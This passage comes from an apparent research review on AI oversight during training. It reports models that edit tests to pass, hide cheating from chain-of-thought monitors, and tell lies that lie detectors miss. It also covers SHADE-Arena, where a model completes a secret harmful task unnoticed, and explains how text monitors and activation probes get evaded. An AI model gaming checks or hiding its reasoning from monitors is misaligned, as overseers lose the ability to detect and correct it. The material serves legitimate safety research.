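By the second row, honest solutions have become seven times as common and the monitor still catches three-quarters of the cheats. A developer who stopped there would have gained a good deal and lost a modest amount of detection. By the end, the model cheats in 20% of attempts, compared with the 89% it would have reached without the monitor in the reward, but the monitor catches none of them. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern. In the toy example, detection declines gradually from the first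 update.

The ratio of honest solutions to unannounced cheats stays at four to one because both earn the same reward. A monitor used only as a filter would leave the same ratio among the solutions it accepted. Baker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can change this ratio, depending on which behaviour is easier to learn. On hard tasks, it will probably shift towards cheating. Each programming problem needs its own solution, but editing the tests works on almost all of them, so a model that learns to cheat on one task can use the same method on the next. In the frontier run, the two general tricks spread to nearly every environment soon after they appeared.

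The design of the reward may have made this worse. A flagged cheat earned 0, the same as an honest failure. On a problem the model was going to fail anyway, cheating could not lower its reward, even if the monitor caught it nine times out of ten. A reward of −1 for flagged cheats would have discouraged the edit itself more strongly, perhaps enough to make cheating of any kind too rare for the model to learn to cheat without announcing it. Baker and colleagues report results only for the reward of 0.

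### A monitor that could not see the actions

The penalized run also differed from OpenAI's normal practice in that the monitor read only the chain of thought and never saw the model's actions. If the monitor found nothing suspicious in the chain of thought, the model could openly edit a test and still receive the reward.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* attributes this objection to Josh Levy, who commented on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a 2025 forum post in which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the paper. The model could satisfy the monitor either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and not writing about it was easier. Levy thought the model would almost certainly have learned to stop cheating if the monitor had also covered its actions. On this view, the experiment shows the danger of supervising too little of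 what a model does, and the remedy is to supervise more of it.

Baker and colleagues say they withheld the actions from the monitor to study pressure on the chain of thought in isolation. They grant that showing a monitor everything, as they did with the frontier model, may be more natural. OpenAI acknowledges in its public summary that this way of cheating was possible only because the monitor could not see the actions.

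Levy is probably right about this environment. An edited test is visible in the actions, so a monitor with access to them would have penalized the cheat itself. The experiment shows that penalizing reasoning can produce hidden cheating, but it provides little evidence about how often this would happen in a normal training run with a monitor that also sees actions.

The objection is weaker for cheats that are hard to recognize from actions. In the frontier run, the monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the instances of two crude tricks. If training removed the evidence from the reasoning, a monitor that saw both would have to rely mostly on the actions. Training would then favour cheats that the actions don't reveal. Levy had a similar doubt, noting that an action may be a bare instruction at the end of a long chain of reasoning, and that nobody may be able to judge it without knowing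 that reasoning.

An experiment by Anthropic offers some support for broader monitoring. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how the company trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code, with different monitors in the reward. Reasoning helped the model succeed when the reward included only a monitor of the final code, and also when it included only a monitor that read both the code and the reasoning. When the reward included both monitors, the model could not use reasoning to raise its success rate without alerting the one that read its reasoning. The result suggests that two different monitors together can be much harder to evade than either alone, at least for a model of that ability and with that amount of training.

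Baker and colleagues also note that their result may not extend to every kind of cheating. Editing a test is simple, but the more elaborate cheats they found in the frontier run might be hard to carry out without writing out a plan. They expect this protection to weaken as models grow, because larger models do more computation for each token and should need less written reasoning to reach the same performance.

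### A reproduction on open models

For a while, only OpenAI had shown this effect, on models and infrastructure that outsiders couldn't examine. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces it on open-weight models. The reward again combined task success with the verdict of a monitor that read the reasoning, and the models again learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave.

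The reproduction used two environments. In one, called Largest Island, the model can earn the reward only by cheating, so hidden cheating there is unsurprising. The other is based on Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of simple programming exercises, and always offers an honest way to earn the reward. Hidden cheating appeared there too, which is more informative because the model could have satisfied both parts of the reward by solving the exercises.

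Open weights also allowed the researchers to fit probes to the model's activations at the chain-of-thought tokens. The probes did not contribute to the reward, which came from the task and the text monitor. They still detected cheating with high recall after the text monitor had stopped working. A detector left out of training could therefore find information about the cheat in the model's activations even while the model wrote harmless-looking text.

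High recall alone doesn't make a probe useful, because a probe that flagged everything would have perfect recall. A developer needs to know how many cheats the probe catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and whether it still works on tasks unlike those used to fit it. In Largest Island, a high reward is enough to identify a cheat without a probe. The programming exercises are a better test because honest and dishonest solutions can both succeed there.

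The study also found that cheating weakened the relationship between the model's activations during its reasoning and those during its answer. This is consistent with the model's reasoning having become detached from what it does next. A probe fitted to one part of an episode might therefore not work on the other.

### Which rewards on reasoning do harm?

Kokotajlo, who had argued for research of this kind since 2023, concluded from OpenAI's result that developers shouldn't mix process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps, with outcome supervision, which rewards good results. He thought each was fairly safe on its own. Pure process supervision gives a model little reason to hide anything, though he expected it to produce less capable models. Pure outcome supervision encourages a lot of cheating, but the cheating is visible in the model's reasoning.

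This rule may be broader than necessary. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, set out to explain why some experiments that put pressure on reasoning had damaged monitorability and others had not. The post summarizes a Google DeepMind paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward into two terms:

R = R_output(final output) + R_CoT(chain of thought)

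R_CoT depends only on the text of the reasoning, so it changes which words the model writes, while R_output depends on the result, so it changes the computation that produces it. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the text describes this computation reasonably well at the start, because language models strongly tend to reason openly. In their account, whether training breaks this connection depends on how the two terms are related.

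The two reward terms, R_CoT for the reasoning and R_output for the output, are *in conflict* if no text that scores well on R_CoT can describe the computation needed to score well on R_output. The paper predicts that monitorability will fall in this case. Its example is OpenAI's penalized run, where R_output rewarded cheating on the tests and R_CoT rewarded reasoning that didn't mention cheating, so reasoning that accurately described the cheat could not score well on both.

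The terms are *orthogonal* if some text both scores well on R_CoT and accurately describes the computation. For example, a developer might reward a model for reasoning in capital letters. The model could still write, in capitals, that it was going to hack the tests, and a monitor would catch it as easily as before. Monitorability is therefore predicted to stay the same.

The terms are *aligned* if writing text that scores well on R_CoT makes the model do computation that also improves its output. For example, rewarding logically sound steps in a derivation aligns the terms, because a model that writes sound steps is more likely to reach the right answer. The paper predicts that monitorability will improve in this case.

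To test the predictions, Kaufmann and colleagues classified several reward pairs and trained models on them. In one task, the model had to insert a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to track a coin's state through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Some experiments used full reinforcement learning, and others used an in-context version, in which the model learns from rewards shown in its prompt.

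In both tasks, monitorability collapsed under rewards classified as in conflict and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. This supports the first two predictions better than the third, which was that aligned rewards would improve monitorability. The post reports only that they caused no drop, though monitorability may already have been too high to improve much.

One of the conflicting rewards, a penalty on long reasoning in the coin task, had nothing to do with misbehaviour. It led the model to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer be sure what the model was tracking. The developer's purpose therefore doesn't determine whether a reward is harmful. Baker and colleagues had named shorter, cheaper reasoning as one of the commercial pressures on the chain of thought, but had not yet seen it cause problems. Removing the reasoning term altogether does not guarantee safety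 either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can also affect the reasoning.

The framework gives some support to the view that the strict withholding rule is too broad. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a reward for clear, readable reasoning may be roughly orthogonal to most task rewards, while a penalty for thoughts of reward hacking conflicts with them. Its author is also fairly comfortable with the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, where the reasoning and the answer are supposed to follow the same safety policy.

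The framework is hard to apply before training. A penalty on thoughts of cheating conflicts with the task reward if the tests have a loophole and is harmless if they don't. To classify the penalty, a developer must know which behaviors the task reward reinforces, and developers monitor coding runs largely because they don't know this.

In the open-model reproduction, every programming exercise had an honest solution, so some innocent text could accurately describe a way to earn the full reward. Read literally, the definition makes the two terms orthogonal in this case, yet the models still learned to hide their cheating. The outcome seems to depend on which strategies a model finds during training, and it may not find the honest one first.

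Kaufmann and colleagues also found conflicting rewards much harder to optimize than the others. Models reason openly by default, so it took strong pressure to change this, which may explain why some earlier experiments produced no obfuscation even though the reward favoured it. Their work mainly concerns tasks the model needs written reasoning to do, whereas OpenAI's model did not need it to edit a test.

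## What happens when a model is trained against probes of its activations

OpenAI's penalized model could leave its plans out of its reasoning because it did not need to write them down. Hiding from a probe looks harder. A probe reads the numbers the model computes with, and some of those presumably have to differ between cheating and honest work, or the model could not choose between them. A model penalized on the probe's score might therefore have to stop cheating to avoid the penalty. Whether it does depends largely on how the score is used in training.

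### Two ways to use a probe's score

A linear probe gives the activations h at one layer the score

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score changes only when the activations h move along the direction w, so they can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting the score.

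One way to train against the probe is to differentiate through it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, add the score to the ordinary loss for predicting text:

L = L_text + λ p(h)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the score with respect to the activations h is p(1 − p)w, so every update moves h in the direction opposite to w, the probe's own weights.

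The other way is to subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning. The algorithm then receives one number per episode and never sees w. The expected reward shows what this leaves out. If P(x) is the probability that the model writes text x, and R(x) is the reward for it, then the expected reward is J = Σ P(x) R(x), and its slope with respect to the model's weights has two parts:

∇J = Σ R(x) ∇P(x) + Σ P(x) ∇R(x)

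When the reward depends on a probe of the model's activations, it can change because the model writes different text or because the activations behind the same text change. Policy gradient methods estimate the first effect and ignore the second. They make text with a low probe score more common, but they do not push the model to disguise the activations behind a given text. Those activations may still change as a side effect.

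A developer can remove the second sum by feeding the model's text into a frozen copy of the original model and reading the probe there. The trained model's own activations then don't directly affect the score, so training can lower it only by changing what the model writes.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, finds training against a probe less concerning when gradients do not pass through it, but says he does not know how much harder the probe is to break this way. One commenter on the essay guesses that reinforcement learning is worse, because differentiating through a probe mostly defeats that one probe, while a model that learns from rewards finds ways of behaving that defeat many.

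### A frozen probe and a fresh one

A probe can stop working even though the activations still contain the information it was meant to detect. Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are (0, 0) during honest work and (4, 0) in the deceptive examples used to fit the probe. Because h₂ is always 0 in this data, the probe gives it no weight, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4. The model also cheats on coding tasks, where its activations are (4, 3). The probe scores these cheats at σ(4), or 0.98.

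The developer now adds the score to the loss while keeping the probe frozen (w and b stay fixed). The penalty pushes h₁ down and puts no pressure on h₂, so the activations for cheating move to (0, 3). Later layers can still use h₂ to tell cheating from honest work, and the model keeps cheating. A new probe fitted to examples from the trained model might have w = (0, 2) and b = −3.

| Activity | Activations | Frozen probe | Fresh probe |
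|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Cheating before training | (4, 3) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Cheating after training | (0, 3) | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The frozen probe gives 0.02 whether the model has stopped cheating or still cheats with different activations. The fresh probe distinguishes the two cases, but to fit it the developer needs labelled examples of cheating from the trained model, and therefore another way to recognize cheating.

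Developers could retrain the probe every hundred steps and penalize the newest version, to catch the distinction if it moves. In the example, training against the new probe would push h₂ to zero as well. If cheating still earned reward, the distinction would have to survive in a form that no linear probe can read. The cheats might end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with honest work at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates these two groups, but a later layer can easily combine the two numbers to tell them apart.

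For this reason Nanda worries more about retrained probes than about frozen ones. He says retraining would probably make the method more effective, but it also seems likely to produce models that are hard to probe. A commenter objected that if new linear probes could still find a model's representations each time they had moved, they might well continue to do so. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". A series of retrained probes penalizes every direction in which a linear probe could find the concept, while a frozen probe penalizes only one. Nobody has yet shown how soon retraining would make a large model hard to probe.

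Wehner and Fritz tested training against frozen probes. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training, to respond to toxic internet comments, and fitted probes to tell its toxic responses from its harmless ones. They compared the loss term above with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each prompt, the original model wrote five responses. The one with the lowest probe score was used as the preferred response and the one with the highest as the rejected response. As a control, they also had a classifier that read only the text choose the pairs.

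The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. The researchers did not use the held-out probes in the model's training, and they fitted the fresh probes afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
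| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with probe loss | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe loss weakly reproduced the pattern in the two-dimensional example. The probes used in the loss became slightly less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning, and newly trained probes recovered the lost accuracy. But the probe loss hardly reduced toxicity from its starting level of 22%, so it may have been too weak to test the probes seriously.

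DPO reduced toxicity much more, from a starting rate of 23%, and the probes that chose the pairs still worked afterwards. The probes deteriorated most when the text classifier chose the pairs, although that training used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer responses by their probe scores may encourage it to keep the features that the probe reads. The results are too noisy to support much theory, since each condition was run only once and the toxicity rates come from only 100 prompts. Toxicity is also plainly visible in a response, unlike the deception that developers most want probes to find.

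### Lie detectors in preference learning

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), by Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tests a setting in which deception is rewarded. The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant's records show that a fault made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the fault, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal. A response counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the given facts, so the researchers could check the results without relying on the lie detector.

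The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. The researchers used it to help simulated labellers choose between the two responses. These labellers could not recognize lies and liked them better than the truth, but a careful reviewer checked any response the detector flagged. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 5% of the time.

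Raising the detector's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it flags, also raises the number of false alarms. The detector could catch most lies with one false alarm per thousand truthful responses, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over a tenth of the truthful ones. A developer who pays for each review therefore has a reason to accept a lower TPR.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on the resulting labels with two algorithms. One was DPO, which was off-policy here, meaning that the model learned only from responses already in the dataset and not from its own. The other was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method in which the model wrote eight responses to each prompt and learned from their scores. A reward model, another language model trained to imitate the labellers, scored the responses.

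After GRPO, 8% of the model's responses were deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, and models lied in more than 85% of responses when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below roughly 70%. DPO kept lying below 25% at realistic TPRs, with a rate of 15% at a TPR of 82%. In the paper's abstract, the 85% figure is for GRPO with weaker detectors and the 25% figure is a ceiling for DPO over a range of detectors, so the two figures don't compare weak and strong detectors under the same algorithm.

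The GRPO models must have learned which lies the detector missed. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This beats the 1 point for telling the truth only if t is below one-third. At a TPR of 70%, such a lie would earn −0.1, so a model that could not predict which lies would escape detection should have become honest. Instead, the models came to tell almost exclusively the kind of lies that the detector missed.

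DPO gave the model little chance to do this, because the model could learn that the labels sometimes favoured lies but could not try out new wordings and see which ones scored well. At a TPR of 82%, a model that lied only as often as the labels favoured lying would lie in about 17% of responses, close to the 15% that Cundy and Gleave observed.

The penalty for drifting from the original model also made a large difference. GRPO maximizes

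reward − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, here the original after some fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL averages, over the trained model's own responses, the logarithm of how much more likely they are under π than under π₀. At the study's usual β of 0.1, a model that settles on responses it has made 1,000 times as likely pays a penalty of about 0.7. An undetected lie gains 1 point over the truth on the labellers' scale, so this would still be worthwhile. Responses made a million times as likely would cost about 1.4, which is more than the lie gains.

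With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β lowered the lying rate towards zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. At the lowest values, the model used the same template for nearly every answer, beginning with a statement of caution and a reference to "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β had much less effect.

The detector always read the original model's activations, including when Cundy and Gleave evaluated the results, so the trained model could not have lowered a lie's score by changing how it represented the lie. The models therefore evaded the detector through their wording, and the study does not test whether a model would learn to hide its activations, as in the two-dimensional example. The evasion was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored just under the threshold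 but well above truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

Some of the honesty in these results may depend on the reward model failing to learn which lies the detector misses. As the detector's TPR rises, the data contains fewer undetected lies to learn from. When the researchers gave the reward model more exact information about which lies had escaped detection, the TPR had to reach about 75% before GRPO produced honest models, instead of 60% in that comparison. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, but they also represent deception more clearly, which makes detectors more accurate. Trials with models of one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend.

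False alarms can also give the model information about the detector. In a variant without review, every flagged response was penalized, so truthful responses that set off the detector lost points too. Lying was rare when the detector's true positive rate was 80–90% but rose again at higher rates, where false alarms were common. The researchers call this result preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model accounts for some of it.

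They conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector's true positive rate is above 90%, the algorithm is off-policy, the KL penalty is strong, and a separate detector is kept out of training for checking. The KL condition may be hard to meet, since developers of reasoning models have been using ever weaker KL penalties. The experiment also favoured honesty in ways that a real training run might not, because Llama had already been trained to be honest and a truthful answer was always available and easy to write.

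### Hiding in the words or in the activations

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 FAR.AI paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, studies the same question in programming tasks, where an honest solution may be hard to find. The model can earn the reward by writing the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem, and models learn to do this in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then add a penalty based on a deception probe.

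A model can keep cheating with a low probe score in two ways. In an *obfuscated policy*, the model changes what it writes, typically by adding a justification for the hard-coded answers, and the probe responds less to the new text. In *obfuscated activations*, the text remains deceptive, but the model's internal representations change so that the probe no longer responds to it. A person reading the output may notice an obfuscated policy, but obfuscated activations call for a new probe.

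Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the probe penalty, and that the penalty itself encouraged only obfuscated policies, as the two-part slope of the expected reward predicts. When the probe and KL penalties were both strong enough, the models became honest. Cundy and Gleave had also found that a strong KL penalty favoured honesty, so this result now holds in a second setting, where cheating arose without labellers who liked it.

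### The dispute over Goodfire

These experiments became part of a public argument in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it wanted to use its tools to shape training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, with little idea of what the model learns from each example. Goodfire argues that interpretability could show developers this during training and let them choose what to keep.

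In the essay's example, a model trained on arithmetic problems solved in the style of a pirate learns both arithmetic and pirate talk. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, can show which features an update would strengthen. A developer could then keep the changes related to arithmetic and drop those related to pirates.

Goodfire concedes that the obvious versions of this fail. If a developer deletes the pirate direction from each update, the model develops another way to represent pirate talk, because training on the text still rewards it. If a developer differentiates through a probe, the model learns to evade the probe. Goodfire says it has found modifications that keep working under substantial training, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change).

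The main evidence is a study of hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT using several probes. Some located factual claims in the model's text and estimated which were false. When these probes flagged a claim, the model had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and their score formed part of the reward. These scoring probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers also rewarded legible, relevant text.

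The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserted corrections reducing false claims in the text the model wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. It still made about 63 factual claims per response, so it did not avoid hallucinations simply by saying little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, judged whether the claims were true.

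The reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, and the success rate was about the same whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the original's, although this was tested on only one run. They conclude that correcting mistakes was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, but accept that this could change with further training. The result is encouraging for the use of frozen copies, but it comes from a task in which nothing else in the reward favoured hallucination. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where the labellers liked lies, a similar setup produced evasion whenever the detector was weak.

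Critics thought Goodfire's plan broke the withholding rule. In the forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson asked whether the company was managing the risk, and suggested that choosing among parts of an update might differ from penalizing bad thoughts. JBlack replied that this would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part. Since they can't, the training pressure shifts to whatever they don't understand.

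This accurately describes what happened with GRPO and the weaker lie detectors, where the models came to word their lies in ways the detectors missed. But it doesn't always hold. The strongest detectors in the same experiment also missed some lies, yet the models became mostly honest. A gap in a developer's understanding harms training only if the model finds it and gains enough by using it.

Nanda makes a similar point in defending research on such methods. He argues that training tends to produce whichever successful behaviour is easiest to learn. A safeguard therefore has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by breaking it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the safeguard only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn. The FAR.AI studies support this. Better detectors and stronger KL penalties both make evasion harder relative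 to honesty, and both made the models more honest.

Nanda wants researchers to find out whether these methods work and what they damage, but he does not claim that frontier developers should start using them now. He doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be an independent check, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He thinks the research carries little immediate risk because changing the training systems of large developers would be painful. Some commenters disagreed. One estimated that the changes would take a few days at most, and Nanda accepted that using a probe's score as a reward would be easier than the other methods.

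Bronson Schoen replied that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought, and then its internals. If a developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing deeper left to check, and the training may only have obfuscated the internals. Schoen therefore considers the need for a held-out detector the core of the case against training on internals.

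Schoen also expected developers to put the burden of proof on the wrong side. If adding a probe to the reward appeared to solve reward hacking, they would use it unless someone had already shown that it caused obfuscation. He pointed out that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to make the case that training against chains of thought causes obfuscation, and still used deliberative alignment without showing that it avoided this problem.

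Nanda answered that "held out detector" covers many possibilities. Training that breaks linear probes may not break non-linear ones, and training against a probe for one concept may not affect probes for another. Goodfire similarly proposes training with tools that use few resources and testing with tools that use more, while admitting that all its tools may share assumptions about how models represent information. Wehner and Fritz's results give Nanda's answer a little support, since held-out and fresh probes mostly still worked, but all the probes were linear and for toxicity.

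Neither FAR.AI study removes Schoen's difficulty. The researchers could tell honest models from evasive ones because they had set up tasks in which lies contradict the given facts or cheats appear in the code. A developer can expect a good result under the conditions for honesty that they report, but confirming that result when nobody knows the truth would still require a detector that training has left intact.

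Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the withholding rule for language models. He calls the straightforward version of interpretability-in-the-loop training almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought. But he thinks a different kind of AI could use such training, and takes human compassion as his example. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be able to read something in the brain's model of the world.

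On his account, this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, using prediction errors for beliefs and rewards for desires. A reward based on what someone believes therefore doesn't directly push those beliefs into a form that the reward system can't read. In a language model, the same weights hold whatever serves as beliefs and desires, and a reward can change all of those weights.

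Running a probe on a frozen copy of a language model provides a limited version of this separation, because rewards never alter the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes later qualified his argument, adding that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will still make that plan more common. Something similar happened with Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models, which learned to tell lies that the detector missed even though its readings came from a model that training never changed.

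## Accidental exposure of reasoning to graders, and how the damage was measured

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let some graders read their released models' chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In the experiments described so far, researchers put a monitor or probe into the reward on purpose, in settings where they could count the lies or cheats by other means. The two companies had to work out how the exposure had affected their models' reasoning without a reliable count of what the models might be leaving out.

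### Anthropic's exposed environments

Anthropic described its error in an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it does not train against monitors of the chain of thought or of activations, with two exceptions. It had used filters with access to the chain of thought on some fine-tuning data taken from earlier models' transcripts. A technical error in some training environments had also given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

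The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning was included in the input to a preference model, a language model trained to judge the quality of responses. The reasoning could then affect the score, which it can't do when the grader is a program that only runs unit tests.

The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review of the OpenAI case applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research noted in its post on Anthropic that a separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

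In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates, which Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes. The figure for Mythos Preview fell to 5.1%, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. But the list of affected models grew, and Zvi describes the figures as lower bounds.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
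|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The last column, calculated from the shares, helps show how easily Anthropic could have caught the problem. Redwood Research guessed that many teams had built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. It thought that someone who read the grader's exact input for 100 random episodes would probably have found the error behind the 8% figure in a few hours. This is right for a leak of that size, but a sample of 100 would usually miss the smaller leaks. Someone would have to read about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects one in a thousand. Finding leaks that small takes an automated check, such as Redwood Research's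 test with altered reasoning.

Anthropic thought it had removed almost all the leaks, but found more in further analysis. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, reports that the company is now hiding reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires to them. The new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to the brokerage Webull's news feed.

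In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one somewhat reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes any signals hidden in the choice of words, so the model was evidently not relying on such signals to solve these problems. But this test cannot detect reasoning that the model never writes down.

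SHADE-Arena comes closer to answering that question. It gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and measures how often the model completes the secret task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks its private test of the same kind, Minimal-LinuxBench, is closer to how its own staff use the model. On that test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

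By August, on Zvi's reading, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence of that damage. Mythos Preview had the most exposure of any model in the table, but it was also a large step up in ability, which alone may have made it better at keeping secrets. Anthropic would need a second copy trained without the error to separate the two explanations.

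A comment on Redwood Research's post suggests an easier check, comparing how the same model behaves on different tasks. If exposure caused the damage, Mythos Preview should be better at keeping secrets out of its reasoning in office work and computer use than in software engineering, where the April account reported no exposure.

### OpenAI's exposed graders

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had accidentally been shown models' reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the result. OpenAI showed an early draft to Redwood Research, which published a review. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the episodes. The exposure also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. The detection system is the main safeguard against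 this happening again.

OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. As part of the evidence, it compared scores from a grader that saw the reasoning with scores from one that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Seeing the reasoning therefore influenced the scores no more than small changes in a prompt did.

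OpenAI tracked a monitorability score that stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. How reassuring these results are depends on what the score measures.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The score comes from the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They point out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor reasoning written in French, however frank the reasoning is.

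Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to obtain the right answers against which they score a monitor.

In an *outcome-property* test, the result shows what the model did. One set consists of impossible coding tasks, such as those requiring a running time that no program can achieve. If the unit tests pass, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

A *process* test uses problems that have only a few known methods of solution and an answer that is hard to guess. One physics question asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given the distance it travels in its lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each relying on particular results from relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of the three, so the monitor checks whether the model's reasoning contains any of them.

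In an *intervention* test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a note to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favours option D. If the model then chooses D more often, the monitor should find signs of the note's influence in the reasoning.

The score multiplies the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, by the true-negative rate (TNR), which is the share of cases without the property that the monitor leaves alone:

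g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which Guan and colleagues square to penalize failures more heavily. A perfect monitor scores 1, a monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at impossible coding tasks and cheats in 500. The monitor flags 450 of the cheats and 50 of the other attempts. Its true positive and true negative rates are both 0.9, so their product, g-mean², is 0.81. After more training, the model cheats in only 50 of 1,000 attempts. The monitor flags 45 of those cheats and 95 of the other 950 attempts, so both rates and g-mean² are unchanged.

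F1, a more common measure that combines recall with precision, would fall from 0.90 to 0.47. The monitor is as good as before at recognizing each kind of attempt, but false alarms now outnumber the cheats it catches. Because F1 depends on the rate of misbehaviour, which varies between models and over the course of training, it can't show whether the reasoning has become less informative.

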